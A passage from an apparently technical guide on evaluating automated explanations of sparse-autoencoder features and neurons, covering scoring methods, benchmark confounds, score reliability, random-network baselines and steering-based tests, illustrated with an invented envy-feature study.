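4. Compare. A program turns the match between predictions and activations into a score.

The group found its 50 features by running its own envy passages through the SAE, but it should give the explainer ordinary text, where the features can be active on things other than envy. Within the envy passages, a feature that is active on every kind of complaint will be active mainly on envious ones. The explainer would name it after envy, and a scorer tested on more of the same passages would confirm the name.

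### Four scores

Simulation is the original score. The scorer predicts an activation for every token, often on a scale from 0 to 10, and the score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual activations. Take a new passage of six tokens:

| | So | Clara | got | the | solo | again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation (a) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Predicted activation (p) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 6 |

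Both rows have a mean of 3, so

r = Σ(a − 3)(p − 3) / √(Σ(a − 3)² × Σ(p − 3)²) = 39 / √(52 × 44) = 0.82

In practice, researchers calculate a score from the tokens of many passages together. The square of the correlation, here 0.66, is the share of the variation in the actual activations that a straight-line fit to the predictions accounts for. This is why Bills and colleagues could say that a description scoring 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's behaviour on the texts where it is most active.

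Researchers have traditionally calculated simulation scores only on passages where the feature is active somewhere. This is a weakness because the score doesn't drop when a description also fits passages where the feature is inactive.

Detection includes the silent passages. The scorer reads whole passages, some with the feature active and some without, and answers yes or no for each. Researchers often summarise the answers as balanced accuracy:

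balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

The active passages are the true cases. If the scorer answers yes to seven of ten active passages and two of ten inactive ones, balanced accuracy is (0.7 + 0.8)/2 = 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Plain accuracy is also 0.75, but only because the two groups are the same size. With ten active passages and 990 inactive ones, a scorer that always answers no has an accuracy of 0.99 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) instead reports the AUC, which equals balanced accuracy when the scorer gives only yes-or-no answers.

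Even with a high detection score, a scorer can produce far more false alarms than correct detections when the feature is rarely active. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a typical SAE feature is active in less than 0.01% of passages, or fewer than 100 in a million. If the scorer makes no mistakes on 100 inactive passages, its true false alarm rate could still be 3%, which would mean about 30,000 false alarms in a million passages. Detection also doesn't require the scorer to identify which token the feature responds to.

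Fuzzing tests whether a description identifies the right tokens within a passage. The scorer reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. In some passages the feature is active on the marked tokens, and in others the wrong tokens are marked. The score is again balanced accuracy or AUC. Suppose a feature is active on the word "got", but only in envious sentences, and the explainer writes "the word 'got'". The fuzzing score will be high because the scorer will recognize nearly all the correct marks. The same description will do badly in a detection test because "got" also appears in many passages where the feature is inactive. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both scores for this reason.

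The prompts for detection and fuzzing are easy to mix up. The detection prompt in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tells the scorer to answer 0 "if the tokens are mislabeled", but detection tests don't mark any tokens. The wording seems to be left over from fuzzing. A capable scorer probably still does the intended task, but mismatches like this are a good reason to read a published prompt before reusing it.

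The formula for purity is less settled. In its simplest form, purity is the share of passages with an active feature that fit the description. This equals the sensitivity from a detection test on the same passages, but researchers interpret it as a measure of whether the feature responds to one kind of thing. The result depends on the minimum activation that counts as active. Suppose the envy feature is active in 1,000 passages, and a labelling model checks them all against two descriptions.

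| Passages counted | Fit "resentment of a rival's success" | Fit "unhappiness about another person" |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest 100 | 90% | 98% |
| Strongest 500 | 66% | 96% |
| All 1,000 | 45% | 92% |

The feature looks mixed unless the group counts only strong activations or chooses broad words for the name. Purity measures only passages where the feature is active, so the name "text in English" might well score 100%.

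A high score on the other measures doesn't show that a feature responds to only one kind of text either. *DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into more specific subunits, describes a neuron in a small Gemma model whose automated explanation score was 0.93 even though it responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

### Scores and human ratings

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well descriptions of 81 features fitted particular passages (700 in total), from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (describes the activation of the tokens). The correlation between a feature's average rating and its score was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With only 81 features, each correlation is uncertain by more than 0.1, so the order of the three could be due to chance. Two methods that need less compute did clearly worse. One measures how similar the embeddings of the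 description and the passage are (0.32), and the other measures whether the description helps a language model predict the passage (0.34).

The main scores follow human judgement moderately well, but the four-point scale used for that judgement does not penalise a description for also fitting thousands of texts in which the feature is inactive. Leo Gao, who worked on the 2023 neuron study, had noticed during that project that explanations tended to be too broad.

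Bills and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. In the later study, explanations by Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human received similar scores. The similar scores may reflect better models, but they may also mean that the scoring method can't distinguish a good explanation from a very good one.

Fuzzing and detection have largely replaced simulation because they cost less. With Llama 70B as the scorer and 100 passages per feature, Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features costs $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. They estimate that simulation costs $18,700, or $3,600 with a method that needs the model's probabilities for the prompt's tokens. The providers of the best closed models don't supply those probabilities.

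### Choosing the examples and the models

The explainer's description depends on whether it is given only the strongest activations or a wider range. Paulo and colleagues compared the options on more than 500 features, testing each description on 100 inactive passages and 100 active ones, with ten of the active passages from each tenth of the range of activation strength. Descriptions based on the whole range covered more but were sometimes too vague to be useful. Descriptions based only on the strongest examples were short and specific. They excluded inactive passages better but missed many of the weaker activations, and their average accuracy was lower. Testing them only on the strongest examples would not reveal those misses.

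For the envy study, a random sample across the whole activation range is the better starting point, because the group wants to know what else its features respond to. If the strong and weak examples seem to need different descriptions, the group can publish both and say at what activation level one stops applying and the other starts.

The inactive passages matter as much. Suppose the group tests its two candidate descriptions on ten active passages, ten random inactive ones, and ten near misses. Near misses are inactive passages that resemble the active ones, such as passages about a woman grieving for her sister or a tenant furious with his landlord.

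| Description | Yes on active | Yes on random | Balanced accuracy | Yes on near misses | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resentment of a rival's success | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.85 | 2 of 10 | 0.75 |
| Unhappiness about another person | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1.00 | 8 of 10 | 0.60 |

The broad description wins against random text, because random web pages cover unrelated topics such as frozen pizza and stock prices, but it loses against near misses. Random text is still useful for estimating how a description would perform on ordinary documents, so the group should report the two results separately. Paulo and colleagues say that the choice of inactive examples needs more work.

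A language model can help find near misses. Bills and colleagues raised their scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to its explanation, running these through the subject model and having GPT-4 revise the explanation based on the activations. The subject model's activations determine which of the proposed texts are near misses, so this step needs no labels. But texts used for revision can't be reused for the final score.

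Many groups use one model as both explainer and scorer. *Group-SAE* (2024), for example, used Gemini 2.0 Flash for both jobs. Sharing a model can inflate the score, even though the scorer has to predict real activations. Suppose the envy feature is also active on advertisements for expensive cars, but the explainer writes only "resentment of a rival's success". A scorer that associates such resentment with expensive cars will mark the advertisements as active. This correct prediction raises the score, although no human reader would expect car advertisements from that phrase. The score then measures how well one copy of the model can use a phrase written by another. A scorer from another model family is less likely to make the same association, and it costs nothing extra.

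Scores should be compared only when they come from the same scorer. In the tests by Paulo and colleagues, smaller scorers gave lower scores, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores than Llama 70B. If one feature's name gets a simulation score of 0.7 from Claude and another's gets 0.6 from Llama, the difference is weak evidence that the first name is better. Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the name.

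### Describing what a feature does

All four scores concern the texts that make a feature active, not what the subject model does with the feature afterwards. Bills and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron could help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences, and the description "full stops" would fit in either case.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons in two ways. The observational test checks whether the neuron is active on all texts about the described concept and on no others. The intervention test checks whether changing the neuron changes what the model does with the concept, as it should if the neuron carries the concept in the model's computation. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates in the observational test,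 and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect in the intervention test.

Some features are easier to describe by their outputs. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words to do with reputation. The texts on which it is active have no such simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. To describe such features, they strengthen a feature while the subject model writes, and give the results to an explainer. The score for a description z is

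S = average log p(z | text written with the feature strengthened) − average log p(z | normal text)

where p is the probability that a scorer model assigns to the description after reading the text. If the strengthened feature fills the text with good names and lost honour, "words about reputation" becomes more probable and S is positive. Researchers have to compare features at the same strength of intervention, measured by how far it shifts the model's predictions for the next token. A strong enough push can make a model repeat a single word, which is very easy to describe.

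In Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A low fuzzing score can therefore mean that the researchers described the inputs that activate a feature when they should have described its effect on the model's output.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" to the output, both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The existing automatic description, based on the texts that activate the neuron, doesn't mention John. The neuron seems to mix two unrelated subjects when judged by these inputs, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases.

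If the envy group wants to steer with its features or use them to explain the subject model's behaviour, it needs to describe both what activates each feature and what output the feature promotes. A feature active on envious passages might promote words of complaint or grudging congratulation. The group should publish the two descriptions separately and label each one, because a reader who sees only "envy" can't tell which kind of description it is. Descriptions from newer methods, which translate activations directly into text, would need the same label.

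### Is a neuron about one thing?

The share of neurons that researchers can interpret depends heavily on what they count as interpretable. In the 2023 study by Bills and colleagues, only about 0.3% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL had an explanation that scored 0.8 or more. The figure was 1.7% by the measure that Nick Cammarata, who started the project at OpenAI, now calls the study's most generous. The Hindustan Times reports that three years later Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, examined 500 randomly chosen neurons from the same network and estimated that about 70% have one main meaning.

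The sampling error on 500 neurons is only about four percentage points either way, and the network hasn't changed since 2023, so the difference comes from the tools and the criterion. A careful reader can judge that a neuron has one main meaning even if GPT-4 could not use a short phrase to predict its activations token by token.

Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gives higher figures for Qwen3-32B, a newer open model. It counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron, called poles, separately. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Counting poles makes the result look cleaner than counting neurons would, since a neuron with one job when positive and a different job when negative counts as two successes.

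Language models did part of the work on GPT-2 XL, where Cammarata worked "alongside modern AI tools", in the newspaper's words. The essay also describes an automatic tool that misjudged whether a neuron's contexts belonged together. The tool reported several unrelated jobs for a neuron about the Titanic, but in many of these cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. Correcting such errors is reasonable, but if researchers recheck only the neurons that a tool marks as having several jobs, the share counted as having one can only go up. They would also have to recheck a sample of the neurons that it marked as having one job.

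Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Several of the essay's examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

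Cammarata already concedes that the 90% depends on how weak an activation still counts and on what counts as one thing, the same two choices that changed the purity of the envy feature. At weaker activations, a neuron about Donald Trump also responds to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Cammarata calls the number a rough pointer and thinks its exact value matters less than why several things share a neuron. Cammarata argues that a neuron usually starts by responding to one pattern and then extends to neighbouring ones, whereas the older theory was that networks pack unrelated concepts together for lack of space. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and finally to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters are never next to each other.

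The objection is stronger for some of the essay's examples than for others. An image neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars was for years the standard example of a neuron with unrelated meanings. Cammarata redescribes it as a detector of V shapes. This description is broader, but it could have failed a test, because it implies that the neuron should respond to other pointed things and not to round ones. The neuron does respond to V-shaped flames, fox faces and pool tables, and not to a snail's shell. The other example is a neuron described as "Iy, diy and do it yourself". That description explains how the neuron came to respond to these three things, but a scorer can't use it to predict a fourth. Whether it is one meaning or a list of three with a shared history is a matter of definition, and Nanda's stricter reading seems at least as natural.

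Predictions on new text are therefore a better test than a count of meanings. For *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The comparison was with random text, though, so the figure doesn't show whether the descriptions are narrow enough to exclude similar text that doesn't activate the neuron. In a harder test, models used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Passing this test shows that a description captures something that activates the neuron, but if the neuron responds to two different things, a description of only one could still pass.

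Tigges and colleagues agree that the label "one meaning" can depend on what counts as a concept, and they classify neurons mainly by their function in the network instead. By that criterion, most neurons have a single or dominant function, and some have several. Shone and Dunlap count how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the output at the same moment, which happened in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That is compatible with a neuron having many meanings, as long as it adds only one at a time to the output.

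## Testing whether an explanation score depends on the explanation

A high score for the name "resentment of a rival's success" doesn't by itself show that the phrase helped the scorer predict where the feature is active. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, point out that such scores are hard to separate from the work of the explainer and the scorer, and they propose measures of interpretability that need no written explanation. Researchers who want to publish names still have to test them, so they need controls that show how much of a score comes from the name.

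### Test passages that give the answer away

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for rules that score well while ignoring both the explanation and the words of the text. These explanation-free rules use only where the program that built the test cut the passages, which tokens it marked and in what order it listed the passages. The main data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores SAE features with their explanations and scores.

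Neuronpedia's passages are short, and most have the feature's strongest activation in the middle. Among the active passages for 500 random features of GPT-2 small, 91.3% had their peak on the ninth of 17 tokens. In a fuzzing test, the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Correct marks include the strongest token, which is nearly always the ninth, while incorrect marks almost never fall there. A scorer can therefore do well without using the explanation, by answering yes whenever the centre token is marked. This rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models behind the 1,001 scoring runs stored on Neuronpedia.

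The number of marks also helps distinguish active passages from inactive ones. In active passages, the program marks every token with at least 30% of the peak activation, an average of 1.9 tokens. In inactive passages, it marks an average of 3.6 tokens, because it sets the number by counting all the active tokens in the active passages, including the weak ones. A rule that uses only the number of marks scored 0.969.

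| Test items | Position rule | Count rule | Stored model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 500 features | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 features | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Built with EleutherAI's current code, 50 features | 0.978 | 0.944 | none |

The clue differs between programs. The Gemma passages are 127 tokens long and their peak can be anywhere, so the centre rule nearly fails, but the count rule does even better than before. EleutherAI's current program, delphi, no longer centres passages by default, but it always marks position 24 in an inactive passage, so the rule "yes if position 24 is not marked" is almost always right. The setting that should centre the passages is also reversed, so switching it on leaves them uncentred.

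Neuronpedia stores the texts, the activations and the scorers' answers but not the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks for both sets. Given the program's marking rule, the stored activations determine the marks on active passages and the number of marks on inactive ones. The positions of the marks on inactive passages are less certain, because they depend on a version of the code that Chen had to infer. If those positions were random, the centre rule would score 0.880 on the GPT-2 features and beat the model scorers in 523 of 1,001 runs, which is not a significant lead. This uncertainty doesn't affect the count rule, which doesn't use positions.

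To test whether the scorers used the clue in the data, Chen looked at items where the centre rule gives the wrong answer, but there were only 16 for each of three scorers. On 11 items, the feature was active but the centre token had no mark, and each scorer correctly said yes to nine or ten. On the other five, the centre token had a mark but the feature was inactive, and all three scorers correctly said no. This small sample shows no sign that they followed the centre rule. The count rule is harder to dismiss, because the scorers tended to do better on the features where it did better, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. However, features that fire sharply might be easier for both the scorers and the count rule.

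There is a limit to what any rule based on marks can achieve:

best balanced accuracy = (1 + D)/2

D is the largest difference, over all sets of mark patterns, between the probability that an active passage has a pattern in the set and the probability that an inactive passage does. If active and inactive passages have the same distribution of mark patterns, D is zero and no such rule can score above 0.5 on average.

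Removing the marks doesn't stop a scorer from doing well without the explanation in a simulation test, where it predicts an activation for every token. On Neuronpedia's passages, predicting 1 for the centre token and 0 for all others gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations. Chen tried Llama-3.1-8B as a simulator with the real explanations on 49 features. It reached a correlation of 0.386, while the centre rule reached 0.720 on the same features.

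### Finding the passage without finding the token

Simulation scores pool the tokens of several passages, so a scorer can earn a good score by recognising the active passages, even if it has no idea which tokens matter. Take two passages of four tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | Clara | got | the | solo |
| Actual activation | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
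| Prediction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passage B | Dinner | is | at | eight |
| Actual activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predictions treat "the" and "solo" alike, yet their correlation with the activations is 0.54. Chen uses a standard formula to separate the two kinds of success:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

The first term is the contribution from variation within passages. To get r_w, researchers subtract each passage's mean from its activations and from its predictions, then correlate what remains. The second term is the contribution from differences between passages, and r_b is the correlation between the actual and predicted passage means. The weights depend on η², the share of variation in the activations that lies between passages, and η̂², the same share for the predictions. In the example, η² is 18/62, or 0.29. The predictions don't vary within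 a passage, so η̂ is 1, the first term is zero, and the score is η = 0.54.

OpenAI's neuron data from 2023 have this weakness. For each neuron, Bills and colleagues combined the passages on which it is most active with random ones. For 400 of these neurons, Chen calculated that a predictor given only each passage's mean activation, without its tokens, would score 0.288 on average. GPT-4's simulator, which had the explanations, scored 0.160. OpenAI's files also list the five strongest passages first. A rule that predicts 1 throughout those five and 0 everywhere else scored 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. Chen thought of this rule only after seeing the data. GPT-4 did not have the order of the passages, so the result counts against the benchmark but is not evidence that GPT-4 exploited it.

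The formula also helps in comparing scorers. Chen ran Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, on the same neurons and explanations. Jev scored 0.197, 0.037 more than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that lead came from differences between passages and 0.010 from differences between tokens within them. By rank correlation, Jev had no detectable lead. Recognising active passages is a legitimate use of an explanation, and it is all that a detection test measures, but it isn't evidence that the explanation picks out the right tokens.

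Combining the strongest passages with a random sample also makes it hard to catch names that are too broad, because a small random sample contains few of the near misses that would expose them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested whether various scores fall when a concept receives extra, wrong labels, which is roughly what an overly broad name would give it. In two layers of an image network, the ordinary correlation fell in more than 99% of the tests, while the correlation on a top-and-random sample fell in only 49% and 51%.

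### Scores after the clues are gone

Chen also built passages without the position clue. For 49 of the GPT-2 features, these were 64-token passages of ordinary web text, five with the feature active and five chosen at random. The feature's activation could peak anywhere in the active passages. The centre rule's correlation dropped to 0.003, and even the best single position, picked afterwards, reached 0.015.

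On these passages, Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, where each feature was tested with another feature's explanation. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.194 and 0.019, respectively. Both models therefore use the explanation. About 0.285 of Jev's score came from within passages, so it was picking out tokens. Llama's score was not clearly better than the 0.171 from a rule that chooses the best position for each feature, although that rule has to look at the true activations first.

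It is less clear whether the clues have distorted published comparisons between features. If a clue raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. Chen decided in advance to count the clue as harmful if Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's passages correlated more strongly with the centre rule's scores than with Jev's own scores on the new passages. The rank correlations were 0.512 with the centre rule's scores and 0.732 with Jev's own, so the criterion was not met, and the official verdict was "geometry confound present, ranking harm not shown".

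This is only partly reassuring, because the criterion could easily miss a partial reshuffling. When Chen tried it on artificial rankings, it first detected harm when the crop geometry had a weight of 0.6 in the mixture. The test also covers only one scorer, one SAE and 49 features. Jev's average score did fall, from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages to 0.331 on the new ones, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. The new passages are longer and more of them are random, so the clue may not account for the whole drop. Even so, comparing a score of 0.48 from one pipeline with a score of 0.33 from another would be a mistake.

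Scorers trained on such data are more at risk than general language models of scoring well without using the explanation. Chen trained a small network on Neuronpedia's passages to predict which tokens are active, and it scored 0.526 on new features. An identical network that had never received an explanation scored 0.438, 83% as much. The first network's score fell to 0.193 on the passages without the position clue.

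### Scoring the same feature again

A score is of little use if it changes whenever someone repeats the measurement. Researchers at ETH Zürich tested this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* by varying one part of the procedure at a time, using SAE features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They used four collections of text: two general ones (the Pile and C4), Wikipedia, and computer code. They made five random draws of ten passages from the 100 on which a feature is most active. They tried two explainers (Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini) and three paraphrases of each explanation. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

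Their main measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

Suppose the features' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and repeated scores for one feature have a standard deviation of 0.1. The ICC is then 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. If repeated scores vary as much as the features do, the ICC is 0.5. If the features don't differ consistently, it is about zero, and estimates can be slightly negative. The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and then for Apertus.

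| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Passages drawn | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Apart from fuzzing, the scores are stable when only the wording changes, as they should be. The ten highest-scoring features before and after rewording had about seven in common for simulation and nine for detection. The scores are unstable when the passages change, so a group that publishes its ten best features would publish mostly different ones if it drew new passages. With about 240 Pythia features, two random sets of ten share 0.4 features on average, and the top tens by simulation score overlapped no more than that across draws.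 Fuzzing did best when the passages changed, with about two of the ten features in common.

Differences between the explanations don't account for this. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced the description "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions" or something very close to it. The simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. Checking that an explainer gives consistent answers therefore doesn't replace repeating the scoring.

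Some of the instability probably comes from this particular pipeline, and another could do considerably better. Averaged over all the Pythia features, the simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. If each feature had its own independent sample of passages, an average over 240 features would vary by only about 0.02. The averages for Apertus, a different model with different features, follow the same pattern (0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13). Something shared by all the features in a draw must be moving the scores, possibly a random seed that picks passages of the same rank for every feature, but the paper doesn't discuss this. The printed simulation prompt also specifies one number per text, not one per token, and a correlation over a handful of texts is bound to be unstable.

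The figures for fuzzing may be low because the average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, close to the chance level of 0.5. If hardly any feature scores well, scores differ little between features, which keeps the ICC low whatever the wording.

To compare these influences, the researchers modelled each score as an overall mean plus separate random effects for the feature, the text collection, the draw, the explainer and other factors, including which of three SAE architectures was used for each model. They then estimated the variance of each effect. For simulation scores on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50% of the variance, the text collection for 38%, the explainer for 5%, the wording for 4% and the architecture for 2%. (These shares add up to about 100% without the differences between features, so they only compare the five influences with one another.) The architecture's largest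 share was 15%, for detection on Apertus, where the text collection accounted for 46%. The four choices about the procedure together accounted for more variance than the architecture for every score and both models.

Architecture's small share could mean that the scores are too noisy to show which architecture is better, or that the three are about equally interpretable. The estimates are approximate because the researchers did not try every combination of choices. Even so, anyone who compares two SAEs using one draw from one collection can't attribute a small difference in scores to the SAEs.

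Some of the variation between text collections reflects real differences in how a feature responds to each one. One Pythia feature was described as "Diseases, infections, and medical conditions" on Wikipedia and as relating to computer viruses on code. Both descriptions may be right, since the feature could respond to either kind of infection. Similarly, a feature for legal language might score well on contracts and look vague on recipes, and averaging the two scores would hide that difference. Such differences can't account for all of the variation, because the top tens hardly overlapped even between the Pile and C4.

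### Good scores in a network that has learned nothing

Even a stable score that clearly depends on the explanation may be no evidence of what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three versions of the same models with random weights. In the first version, they replaced every weight with random noise with the same mean and variance as the original weights. In the second, they did the same but kept the original embeddings, the fixed list of numbers for each token. The third was the copy of each model saved before training began.

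One control feeds the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding, so even a repeated word gets a different input each time. The activations then contain no information about the text, so explanations of them should fail.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored explanations for 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control's scores stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks did noticeably worse than the trained one. Heap and colleagues present these results mainly as graphs, but they also print scores for 16 randomly chosen features from each version of the largest model, two from every fourth layer. The table gives averages for those features.

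| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Fuzzing AUC | Token entropy, layers 16 to 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Random weights, original embeddings | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| Random weights and embeddings | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| Control with noise for each token | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Sixteen features are too few for a precise comparison, but the last column shows a difference that does not appear in the scores. Token entropy measures how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens, and it is zero for a feature that is active on only one. It rises from the early to the late layers of the trained model, as features begin to respond to more than single words, but stays low throughout the random networks. One feature of a fully random network is active only on the word "vegetables". Its explanation mentions that word and has a score of 0.96.

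That explanation is correct. A random network still receives the same numbers every time the word "vegetables" occurs, and those numbers produce a recognisable pattern in every layer, which an SAE can find. The score measures how predictable the feature is, and a feature that detects one word is very predictable. The word-vector baseline for emotions also does well without anything that a language model computes from context.

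Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random networks give such clean features. First, the input may already have the sparse structure that SAEs are designed to find. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few active directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same few entries of z active, so an SAE can still find the sparse structure. Second, a random network may make its input look sparser. In their experiments, SAEs could describe word vectors with fewer active features after the vectors had passed through a small untrained network, and the same was true of pure noise. They leave open which effect matters more in a full-sized model.

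The comparison shows that a high average explanation score isn't enough to conclude that an SAE has found something the model learned. The average also doesn't reliably identify a poor SAE. One with far too few features reproduced the activations of a one-billion-parameter model badly but had explanation scores similar to those of a proper SAE. The comparison doesn't show that SAEs find nothing in trained models, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that it does. Some features of the trained network were active on many different tokens and still had good explanations, a combination that the random networks lacked. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess in which SAEs recovered meaningful structure much better from trained networks than from random ones.

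In the appendix's printed examples, a feature from one of the random networks is active on the letters "cou" in "couple" and in the French word "découvrir". Its explanation is "Polite expressions of gratitude, commonly used in informal written communication", and its score is 0.946. Either the appendix has the wrong explanation next to the examples, or the feature scored highly with an explanation unrelated to it. Position clues are an unlikely cause, since the control features went through the same procedure and scored no better than chance. Repeating the scoring with shuffled explanations would help to settle this, because the score should fall sharply if it depends on the explanation's words.

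### Controls for the 50 envy features

The group in the invented study can build most of these controls into its scoring run. The last one costs more.

1. Cut the passages at random offsets. The group should run the subject model on longer stretches of text first and then cut out windows in which the peak can be anywhere. Each stretch needs the special token that marks the beginning of a text. When Chen left it out, the activations had a median correlation of only 0.08 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.98 when it was there. The test passages must also be new to the explainer. EleutherAI's code reuses ten of the explainer's passages among the 50 active test passages for each feature.

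2. Match the marks. For every inactive passage in a fuzzing test, the group picks a random active passage of the same length for the same feature and copies its marks, position by position. In theory, no rule based on marks can then beat chance on average. Chen derived this method without building such a test, so the group should run the centre and count rules on the finished items to make sure.

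3. Shuffle the explanations. Each feature gets the name of another, and the scorer runs again. The group should do this once with names of unrelated features and once within its own 50. The second version is harder to pass. If "resentment of a rival's success" scores 0.80 on its own feature and 0.78 on the other 49, it describes envious passages in general and says nothing specific about that feature.

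4. Report the best explanation-free rule beside each score, on the same items. The group should list the rules beforehand, since choosing the best of many afterwards makes the rule look better than it is. For simulation, it should also report the correlation within passages, r_w.

5. Repeat the draw. Five draws are enough to estimate the ICC. If it is low but above zero, averaging several draws helps, by a standard formula:

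   reliability of the average of K draws = K × ICC / (1 + (K − 1) × ICC)

Detection on Pythia has an ICC of 0.18, so five draws give a reliability of 0.52 and 14 give 0.75. If the ICC is zero, more draws don't help, and the group shouldn't rank its features.

6. Compare with a random network. The group replaces the subject model's weights with noise of the same mean and variance, trains an SAE of the same size on one layer, and picks out the 50 features that are most clearly stronger on envious passages. Heap and colleagues needed about 70 hours on one GPU for each version of their largest model, and that covered eight layers. If the random network also yields features that score well as "resentment of a rival's success", the group should check which tokens they are active on. They may turn out to be detectors for "promotion" and "solo", and the group then has to find out whether its original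 50 features are anything more.

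## Judging the text of a steered model

A name can predict where a feature is active and still be wrong about what the feature does. To find out, researchers often turn to steering. They add the feature's direction to the activations while the subject model writes:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the direction and α sets the strength. Nothing else about the run changes, so the difference in the text is an effect of v. If the stories start to express envy, the label "envy" seems to fit v, but a judge, usually a language model, still has to decide whether they do.

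A correct verdict can show that steering with v works, but it takes further evidence to show that the model itself uses v as its variable for envy. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls a successful steering vector a control handle.

### One description, used several times

Several studies from 2026 build on the pipeline of Anthropic's *Persona vectors*. For envy, it would run like this.

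1. The researchers supply the trait's name and a short description. A writer model turns these into pairs of contrasting instructions (such as "resent anyone who has more than you" and "be glad when others do well"), a set of questions, and a rubric for grading the answers.

2. The subject model answers questions under both kinds of instruction. GPT-4.1-mini grades each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that don't fit their instruction.

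3. The researchers compute v from the envious and the other answers by the usual difference of means.

4. The subject model answers further questions with v added, and the same judge grades the answers with the same rubric.

The judge affects how the model is steered as well as the final score. *Persona Matters* (2026) keeps an answer only if GPT-4.1-mini gives it at least 50 for both the trait and coherence, so the judge's scores affect which activations go into the vector. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), the judge's scores also determine the layer. The researchers steered at one layer at a time and chose the layer with the highest trait score among those with acceptable coherence.

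| Part of the pipeline | Produced by | Influence of the trait description |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, questions, rubric | Writer model | Direct |
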